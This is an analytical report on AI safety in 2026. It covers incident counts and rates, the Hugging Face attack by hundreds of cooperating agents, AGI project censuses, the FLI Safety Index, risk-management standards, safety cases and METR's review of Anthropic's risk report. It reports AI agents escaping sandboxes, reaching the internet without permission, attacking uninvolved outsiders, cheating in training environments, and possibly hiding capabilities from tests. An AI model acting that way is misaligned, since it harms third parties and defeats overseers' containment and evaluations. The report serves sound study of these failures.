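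Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from OpenAI. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of what goes wrong, and companies that publish nothing add no cases to the list, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models are seven times as dangerous as OpenAI's or that other companies' models are safe. The number 44 is therefore good evidence that such behaviour happens at several developers, but not of how often it happens.

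Estimates of the accident rate vary widely depending on what is counted. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found no further cases as serious as its four incidents. Those incidents involved seven runs, which gives a rate of about one run per 69 million records. At AISI, Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

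The rates differ mainly because in most of Anthropic's records the model had no opportunity to break into anything. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a route to the internet and a task that it could not easily finish. No company has published that figure. AISI's rate comes closest, but it is based on a few runs of a single exercise. Those runs were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and used.

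The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The events of the summer support this proposal because they show that a company's first explanation of its own accident is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI first misunderstood what its agents were looking for, and Anthropic first blamed a faulty set-up for conduct that it later called misaligned. Both companies deserve credit for publishing the corrections.

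### A warning shot or a security failure?

Some observers consider the Hugging Face attack a warning of much worse to come. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called it a "warning shot" and reported researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Many security specialists see a more familiar kind of failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasised the missed warnings and the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was similarly matter-of-fact about AISI's case, writing that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off.

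Ordinary human error is a credible explanation for these accidents. Staff dismissed an alert, restarted a test too soon and left a connection open, and security teams made mistakes like these long before language models existed. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. OpenAI's remedies include standard practices such as giving each program only the access it needs. If better security practices are enough to prevent such accidents, the accidents are weak evidence of catastrophic risk.

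Containment differed in each case, but the models behaved similarly. OpenAI had tried to seal its environment, and the agents got out. Anthropic mistakenly thought its environment was sealed. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. Each time, a model that was struggling with a task attacked people who had nothing to do with the task. The attacker was the model under test, not an outsider as in an ordinary security failure. OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

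The two explanations are compatible, because a model's alignment affects how often it tries to break the rules and security affects how far those attempts get. Perfect containment would have prevented the harm from all these attempts, but the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to contain thousands of agents that are skilled at finding software flaws. OpenAI warns that a single misconfiguration may now give agents like these enough to exploit.

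These accidents are still a long way from a catastrophe. Nobody is known to have died, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and activity on the message board fell sharply as their runs ended. To threaten human control, agents would need to have an aim that outlasted the task, hide from people, and survive a determined effort to shut them down. METR judged that the agents in its list were far from able to survive such an effort.

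The attack did add evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale. Hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Developers can no longer safely assume, as they could have before July, that a misbehaving agent will act alone. This matters a great deal to a company that plans to hand its research to thousands of agents.

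### What the accidents imply for less careful developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety teams, published safety frameworks and ran dangerous-capability evaluations, so the accidents show that having a safety programme is not enough to prevent them. The accidents happened in tests where the companies had relaxed the programme's protections, which suggests that the protections normally do some good. This inference needs care because the tests also differed from ordinary use in other ways. The models were asked to hack, given some tasks that may have been impossible, and allowed a great deal of time. OpenAI's 100-fold comparison is useful here because it held the tasks constant.

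Safety work explains these accidents only in part. A company that never tested its models for hacking ability would never have run ExploitGym, and a badly contained test can be more dangerous than no test. But OpenAI's agents first went outside their permitted limits during ordinary training, because of missing files, and an untested model would have had the same abilities when the company deployed it.

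Some direct evidence shows how careless training affects a model. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and found problems such as rewarded cheating or broken tasks in more than 10% of them. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and misbehaved more severely than any released model given the same tests. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary carelessness, because a careless developer would also train its models on many sound tasks. AISI reached a compatible result when it compared models from several developers. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks that how a developer trains its models substantially affects how much they cheat.

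Less careful developers may have had no such accidents because their models were not skilled enough. This protection will not last if OpenAI is right that many other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities. A developer might also have had an accident without knowing it. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had published its own case, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. A company that kept no records, or never read them, would have had nothing to disclose, whatever the law required it to report.

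## Surveys of AI projects: who does safety work and who does not

Accident reports come only from organisations that look for accidents and publish what they find. To learn about other organisations, researchers have listed AI projects and recorded what each does about safety.

### Two censuses of AGI projects

The first such list, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Baum tried to find every active project working towards AGI. According to the institute, the sources included 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings and keyword searches on Google. Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries.

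*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) updated the earlier survey and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the apparent growth came from better searching, which now included Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers now estimate that at least 70 projects were active in 2017. They counted projects partly because the number of teams affects the risk in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

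The researchers sorted projects into four categories based on what each had made public. "Active" projects made dedicated efforts on AGI safety. "Moderate" projects acknowledged the issue but made no such effort, and "dismissive" projects argued that the concerns were mistaken. The researchers recorded "unspecified" when they found too little to judge. The table uses the 2020 coding rules for all three sets of projects.

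| Engagement with safety | Baum's 2017 list | Active in 2017, after the wider search | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 26 | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 72 |

Only a quarter of the 2020 projects were active on safety, and safety engagement was unspecified for more than half. The share that at least acknowledged the issue changed little, from 39% in 2017 (after the wider search) to 42% in 2020.

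Acknowledging the issue could also mean very little. Susaro, a small British company, counted as engaged with safety, although Fitzgerald and colleagues note that it dismissed the risks as implausible if developers build AGI correctly.

Baum reported that academic projects were less likely than corporate ones to be active on safety. Academic projects tended to give their goal as advancing knowledge, and corporate ones as benefiting humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020, but their numbers support it only weakly. Of 13 purely academic projects, five (38%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 19 of 42 purely corporate ones (45%). If the researchers had found that one more of the 13 mentioned safety, the academic share would have been 46%.

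Even a real difference in safety engagement between companies and academic groups would need careful interpretation. A company that promises to benefit humanity has a commercial reason to mention safety alongside that promise, while an academic group's work may pose little risk. For example, the survey recorded safety engagement as unspecified for ACT-R, a theory of human thought at Carnegie Mellon University with software for simulating it. A plan for preventing catastrophe would probably have added little to ACT-R in 2020.

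### Why silence is weak evidence

A project listed as "unspecified" may do no safety work, may do some without mentioning it, or may mention it somewhere the researchers missed. The first census listed Leabra, a project at the University of Colorado, as unspecified, and the second changed this to moderate because of a 2017 paper that the researchers had missed in the first. The researchers also searched only in English, and six projects that were already active in 2017 had no public presence that year.

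How much silence means depends on how likely a project is to talk about safety work if it does any. Let s be the share of projects that do safety work, and q the chance that such a project mentions it in public. If no project makes false claims, the chance that a silent project does safety work anyway is

s(1 − q) / (1 − sq).

If half of all projects do safety work but only a fifth of those mention it, a project that doesn't mention it still has a 44% chance of doing some. If nine tenths mention it, the chance is 9%. Silence is therefore almost no evidence about a hobbyist with a single web page, but it is fairly informative about a large company with a press office and worried investors. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a reckless project can also publish a responsible-sounding page.

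A bigger weakness of the censuses is that they count every project equally. Thirty of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. DeepMind and OpenAI, which were already collaborating on safety research, were over 100 times larger than the smallest projects. The count of 38 projects with no visible safety work is a poor measure of risk if most of them were never likely to build anything powerful.

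The surveys also left out most of the research that later proved important. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded projects in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless they openly aimed at AGI, because there were too many to survey. They therefore excluded Google Brain, which they classed as working on narrower AI, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer. They looked for an AGI project at Alibaba and found none. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek had not yet been founded.

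### The 2026 index of leading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of the companies with the strongest models on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the index in July 2026. It was still the latest edition listed on the institute's website in early December.

The institute's staff gathered company documents, research papers, news reports and safety benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts graded the domains that matched their expertise. The experts included Robert Trager, a co-author of two of the racing models, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The institute averaged the experts' grades within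 each domain and then averaged the six domains.

The table shows the results and two facts from the evidence the experts saw. The paper count covers technical research relevant to extreme risks, from 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety | Own safety framework published | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes | 46 |
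| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes | 40 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes | 9 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | No | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | No | 4 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | Yes | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No | 0 |

The index's grade table conflicts with two passages in its text, one that gives OpenAI a C+ and another that implies some company reached C- on existential safety. The table is more reliable, because a C+ requires a score of 2.3 and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C for OpenAI.

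Small changes in the grades mean little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.31, and a drop of just 0.03 points then lowered its grade. xAI's decline from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to dismiss, although this was also the first time xAI had failed to return the index's questionnaire.

The existential-safety column is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. In the grading guide, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy.

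Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better than the rest, largely because of their own research and their support for outside research. The institute found no company with a public plan that included a numerical estimate of the chance of losing control of its AI. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

Even the leading companies had gaps in the other domains. No company had tested the flagship models in the index with a human uplift trial, such as the experiment in which Hong and colleagues gave novices access to language models. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use, so the company began internal deployment without test results that might have given it reason not to.

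### How far to rely on the grades

The index depends mainly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute says that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true. The Hugging Face attack shows how much such evidence can leave out. The institute credited OpenAI with monitoring all its standard internal coding agents, and the panel gave the company a joint top grade for risk assessment. But by late May, OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet without permission during training, which the company monitored much less. Nothing about this was public when the institute finished collecting evidence.

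Companies also lose marks for not publishing their safety practices. Z.ai, for example, has published neither a safety framework nor a plan for monitoring its own use of its models. In its questionnaire, though, it said that it had an internal strategy for AGI, kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days and analysed them for abnormal activity. It also ticked every item on a list of emergency measures, including a live drill in the past year. If all this is true, Z.ai takes more care than its F for existential safety suggests. But the answers were easy to give, and neither the institute nor anyone else outside the company can check them.

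Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary promises partly because they look to their regulators instead. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help with the comparison. Regulation is a weaker excuse than it might be, however, because the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI.

The grades for current harms rely heavily on benchmark tests of the models and records of actual incidents. They depend less on company documents, so they offer a partial check on how much low grades elsewhere reflect a lack of disclosure. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both earned a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F, so the companies that publish the least do not always have the worst-behaved models. DeepSeek and Mistral, however, did badly on both the tests and disclosure.

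The publisher is an advocacy organisation, and some of its indicators reflect its own projects and views. Companies can gain credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The direct effect is small. These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights they could move a company's score by at most

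(2/10) × (1/6) × 4.3 ≈ 0.14 points.

The choice of reviewers could matter more. The institute selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but several prominently advocate stronger AI regulation or taking extreme risks seriously. A panel that included Arvind Narayanan, who expects ordinary institutions to cope with AI, might have graded the same evidence differently. The reviewers also chose how to weigh the indicators within each domain. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or a compromise between an A and an F.

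The overall grade gives existential safety no more weight than information sharing. If existential safety counted for half of the total, Anthropic would fall to roughly a C, OpenAI to a C- and Google DeepMind to a D+, based on the values of the letter grades, but their order would not change. This weighting is arguably fairer than the institute's for judging catastrophic risk, because the institute's current-harms domain includes matters such as watermarks and user privacy.

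The broad division between companies is therefore credible, but the exact grades are not worth disputing. An F for existential safety is a judgement that a company lacks a credible plan, not an estimate of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. That likelihood also depends on how capable its models are. Mistral has the lowest score of the nine, but a company with a better grade and a much stronger model could easily be more dangerous.

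### How much research concerns safety?

The nine companies published 127 papers on extreme risks between January 2023 and May 2026, or about three a month. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of them, almost 90%. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled the original list of papers, and the Future of Life Institute extended it. The papers include work on detecting deception, understanding how models work internally and testing for dangerous capabilities.

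These figures do not show what share of AI research concerns safety, because the index leaves out the companies' other papers and university research. They suggest that the companies' contribution is small compared with the whole field, since the 2023 survey of AI researchers had a contact list of about 20,000 people from just six leading venues. Any percentage would also depend heavily on how safety research is defined. The index excludes papers about hallucination (models making things up), while a broader count might include them, along with work on bias and privacy.

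Most AI papers cover topics such as recognising plant diseases or translating between languages, and they don't each need a matching paper on catastrophe, so a low percentage of safety papers would not be alarming in itself. A more useful figure would be the share of staff and computing power that each frontier developer devotes to preventing severe harm from its own models. Paper counts are a poor substitute, because a safety paper protects people only if a developer applies the result. Anthropic published more safety papers than any other company on the list and still overlooked the tests in which its models attacked outsiders.

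### How capability reaches groups with no safety programme

A small company that wants an agent to find software flaws can learn from published papers which training methods work, without paying to repeat the experiments that failed. It can then download an open-weight model, train it further on the company's own examples, make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and connect it to tools.

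A small company that downloads a model's weights gets the model's abilities without most of the developer's safety programme. Monitoring, emergency procedures and rules about when to stop a test are practices of the organisation that runs the model, so they are not included with the weights. Filtering the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an exception because its effects stay in the model.

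Several companies that release open weights also have the least visible safety work. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all release open weights, and they are the only four companies in the index without a safety framework of their own. Each has signed a more general set of commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". A developer that publishes weights has to do its safety work before the release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

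OpenAI told the institute that before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained a version to be good at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, to estimate the worst that someone else could do with the model. For GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps, OpenAI instead tested a version that does not refuse requests. The difference makes sense because outsiders cannot freely retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers.

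### The head start of closed models

An open-weight release adds less to the danger the further it lags behind the best closed models, because defenders have more time. If maintainers of important software need nine months to repair the flaws that a new closed model finds, and an equally skilled open-weight model appears after six, attackers have three months to use that model for free before the repairs are finished. Early-access programmes for defenders, like Project Glasswing, are more useful when the lag is longer.

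No single number describes this lag well, because it differs between skills and changes quickly. When the Future of Life Institute chose its companies in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on Arena, a public leaderboard. DeepSeek then released a new generation, and by October one of its open-weight models scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. A policy based on a comfortable lag in hacking skill could be out of date after one release.

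### The dispute over openness

AI researchers disagreed about openness long before they had powerful models to release. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll in which experts at a 2009 AGI conference estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company built the first AGI that could pass for a human in conversation. The experts reached no consensus.

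In the 2020 census, 33 of the 72 projects published at least some of their AGI code, including 11 of the 15 academic projects but only 14 of the 39 in private companies. The academic projects were more open than the corporate ones, and they also said slightly less about safety. SingularityNET, one of Goertzel's projects, wanted to make AGI research accessible to everyone, while the Human Brain Project, a large European consortium, worried that armed forces would use open code to cause harm.

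According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models are inherently safer because they are transparent, many people can scrutinise them, and they keep power from concentrating in a few hands. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release.

The argument that openness lets outsiders find and fix flaws is weaker for model weights than for ordinary software. A programmer can read open code, find a mistake and publish a correction. Nobody can yet read most of a model's parameters like this, and a correction does not reach copies already downloaded. Outsiders can still learn a lot by experiment. Højmark and colleagues used gpt-oss to check their measure of reward-seeking, and the attempt to repeat their result relied on published copies of Olmo from different stages of training. DeepSeek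 also releases such copies, which helps safety research that the company does not appear to do itself.

The argument about power is stronger, but it concerns a different danger. If a few companies controlled all capable AI, they or a government that seized their models could abuse that control. Wide access reduces this risk while increasing the number of people who could misuse a model. If 1,000 groups each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, independently of one another, the chance of at least one disaster would be

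1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The marginal risk would be smaller if the same groups could already download something nearly as good.

The benefits of most published research and most open models to science and to defenders probably outweigh the tiny catastrophic risk they add. That could change with the first open-weight model that gives real help with a mass-casualty weapon or can break into well-defended systems on its own. A developer would need dangerous-capability evaluations to know that it was about to release such a model, and four of the companies most likely to release one have published no framework that commits them to act on the results.

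## What experts and auditors count as adequate safety

Anthropic received the highest grade in the *AI Safety Index*, a C+, but a company can do more safety work than its rivals and still do too little. People who have tried to define how much is enough disagree about what the standard should be and who should check whether companies meet it.

### Yudkowsky's six requirements

One of the strictest answers is Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which dates from November 2017. An AI researcher had asked him what a "good project" would look like, meaning an AGI project that someone who wanted to help humanity could join. Yudkowsky listed six requirements and described several levels of performance on each, including "token", an effort that is little more than a gesture.

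| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure (keeping research secret) | Staff can avoid publishing a discovery, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people see only what they need to see |
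| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders say vague things about democracy and sharing the benefits | Leaders commit explicitly to humanity's long-term values and put avoiding harm first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI will not automatically obey them | The technical lead can invent deep new safety methods and has almost unlimited authority to apply them |
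| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

The "improving" level falls between the two, and Yudkowsky did not consider it good enough. On security, for example, a project counts as "improving" once "your little brother" cannot steal its work.

He derived the requirements for secrecy and security from a scenario. He expected the first team with an AGI to need at least a year before it could safely use the system for even one limited task, stopping anyone else from destroying the world. During that year, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe. If only the main ideas leaked, he thought a careless group could build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour. A careful project therefore needs both tight security and a long lead. Similarly, in the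 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team can take more precautions and still win when its lead is larger.

Yudkowsky thought no existing project had adequate safety. He guessed that DeepMind might have some chance if it set up a closed group with trustworthy leaders and proper security, and if that group somehow acquired the right mindset. He thought OpenAI was further behind in several respects but had better safety research. He thought neither had made any progress on alignment mindset, which he saw as the biggest obstacle. He credited only himself and Paul Christiano with deep work on the whole alignment problem, and he considered Christiano's scheme far too expensive.

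An auditor could check some of these requirements, such as whether the code runs on a computer with no outside connection, but could not check alignment mindset in the same way. Yudkowsky wrote that people without it often cannot recognise it in others, and that a new project that wanted it would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares. He also doubted that any written scheme could replace a person able to spot deep problems before they caused a disaster. He may be right about that, but regulators and investors can make little use of a test that only two or three people can administer.

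Yudkowsky's scenario is also dated. He pictured one secretive team well ahead of the rest, but today's leading companies sell access to their models and none has a two-year lead. The lack of a long lead is bad news if his scenario is still broadly correct. It matters less if AI is instead developing through many systems of similar strength, in which case cooperation between companies matters more.

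### What 51 specialists agreed on

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists to find practices that many of them would support. They invited 92 people from AGI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and 51 replied in late April and early May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

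They agreed with nearly everything. For the average practice, 85.2% were in favour and 4.6% against. Seven practices won 98% support, which in a group this size means that all but one person agreed:

- assessing risks before deployment
- evaluating models for dangerous capabilities
- letting third parties audit models
- restricting how people can use models
- red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
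- monitoring systems and their uses
- reviewing research internally before publishing it

Support was weaker for practices that would give competitors a role or limit the pace of development. Scrutiny of one company by another averaged 0.7. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability averaged 0.6 and drew the most opposition, at 16.2%. Notifying other companies had the lowest average, 0.4, and was the only practice without majority support. About 42% supported it, 13.2% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or answered "don't know."

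This consensus is shallower than it looks. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per rating, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording increased agreement. For example, two people can both favour third-party audits while one imagines an inspector who can block a release and the other a consultant who reads a summary.

Employees of AGI companies agreed with the statements more than any other group, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. One possible reason is that Schuett and colleagues based some of the statements on what the companies already did or planned to do. The sample was small and chosen for knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so the survey is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

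Dangerous-capability evaluations and restrictions on users have since become common among frontier developers. Monitoring is less consistent, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Outside assessment has also spread. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents that the companies used internally.

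### Methods from aviation and nuclear power

A standard that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025 is more specific about how a company should decide. It combines emerging practice in AI with risk management from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's four parts.

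A company first identifies risks, including ones nobody has listed before, and works out how each could lead to harm. It then states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Next it chooses measurable signs of danger, called key risk indicators, and pairs each with a key control indicator, which measures whether the safeguards are strong enough. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own, or the company pauses development or deployment. The last part is governance, which includes giving people outside the chain of command the standing to challenge decisions.

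A company that never states how much risk it will tolerate still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot tell what that level is. Stating a limit lets them see it and notice if the company later loosens it.

Suppose a company fears that its next model could help people attack power grids. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. The company sets its tolerance at a 0.01% chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.
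2. It chooses a hacking test as its risk indicator. Its specialists estimate that once a model can solve half the tasks, an attacker with the model's full help has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing such a disaster. They expect 50 serious attackers a year.
3. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be about 50 × 1/5,000 = 1%, which is 100 times the tolerance. The safeguards may therefore let at most 1% of attackers through.
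4. Because the estimates are rough, the company adds a safety margin. It applies the rule as soon as a model solves 40% of the tasks, and it requires safeguards that let through at most 0.5%.

To be 95% confident of meeting that 0.5% limit, testers would need to run about 600 realistic attacks with no successes. If 5% of the attacks succeeded, the yearly risk could be as high as 0.05%, five times the tolerance. The company would then have to delay the model's release until it had better safeguards, and someone who does not answer to the sales team should have the power to enforce the delay.

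The 1 in 5,000 figure is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the true figure were 1 in 500, the safeguards could let through only one attacker in 1,000, before any safety margin. If it were 1 in 50,000, they could let through one in ten. Nobody has good data on disasters that have never happened, so the method cannot give a company certainty, but the company does have to write down its guess, which lets other people dispute it.

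Aviation improved its estimates over decades by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can do the same, because some disasters would be irreversible, capabilities can improve suddenly, and a capable model might hide what it can do. They conclude that AI companies may have to plan further ahead than older industries did.

### Where a safety case fits

A threshold sets the point at which a company should act, but someone still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can do this with a safety case, which breaks a broad claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe", into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. Campos and colleagues treat safety cases as one way to provide positive evidence of safety when security measures and controls on use are not enough.

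Developers usually rely on some mix of these arguments:

- In an inability argument, the model lacks the skills to cause the harm.
- In a control argument, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the skills.
- In an alignment argument, the model is unlikely to try.

In the power grid example, a low score on the hacking test would support an inability argument, and the 600 failed attacks would support a control argument. An alignment argument would be more useful where the danger comes from the model itself.

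Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. In it, Anthropic defends eight numbered claims about misalignment. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and goes unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. If a model did have such pervasive, unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its confidence therefore depends heavily on the first two arguments.

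Several arguments give more protection than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the inability argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, the alignment argument 10% and the control argument 50%. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5%.

But evidence for inability and alignment comes largely from tests, and a model that recognises tests could hide both its skills and its aims. If the two arguments always failed together, the figure would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, ten times higher. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may notice tests more often than it expects and may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

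### Twelve safety frameworks against the standard

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, turned the standard of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues applied them to the safety frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, quoted the passages behind each score, and weighted the four parts of the standard equally.

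On SaferAI's scale, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, between a bare mention of a practice (10%) and a partial treatment of it (25%).

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on each of the 65 criteria.

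| Part of the standard | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is good evidence against any company's claim that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. The gap is widest in governance, where most companies have not adopted arrangements that other industries have used for years. Only Anthropic described something close to an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Copying competitors would improve risk analysis less, because the best commitments combined score only 39% there.

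Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. None committed to a process for finding new categories of risk. This gap looks more serious since the Hugging Face attack, in which agents cooperated in a way nobody had planned for. On the risk of losing control of a model, companies mostly described research they hoped to do and few existing safeguards.

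Several companies also measure marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what their competitors already pose. This is reasonable to measure, but if all companies lower their standards to match the least careful one, each can truthfully report that it added little risk.

The scores measure only what companies wrote in their frameworks. They don't reflect whether a company exceeds or breaks its promises, or whether a clearly written threshold is far too high. This focus on written commitments explains why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here but much lower in the *AI Safety Index*, which also counts research and other evidence. Meta's framework describes specific disasters, such as an AI breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

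SaferAI had some ties to what it was judging. Siméon Campos helped write the standard and also took part in the scoring, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third. The published quotations and reasons for each score let readers check for favouritism. The scores also apply only to the versions assessed. Companies keep revising these documents, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that earned it 34%.

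### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frameworks describe what a company intends to do, so reviewers need other evidence, such as a risk assessment, to judge whether particular models are safe. Anthropic first practised writing one in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low".

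Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

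The reviewers had read an internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report and did not examine Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither. METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

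The reason METR gave matters more than the rating, because limited capability is a form of protection that companies are working hard to remove. In the invented safety case above, the chance that all three arguments fail is 0.5%. Suppose the next model plainly has the skills to cause a catastrophe. The inability argument is then certain to be wrong, and the same calculation becomes

1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

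The risk rises tenfold even though the company has been no less careful. To bring it back to 0.5%, the company would have to make its alignment and control arguments, taken together, ten times as reliable. A "low" rating for one generation of models therefore gives little reason to expect the same rating for the next.

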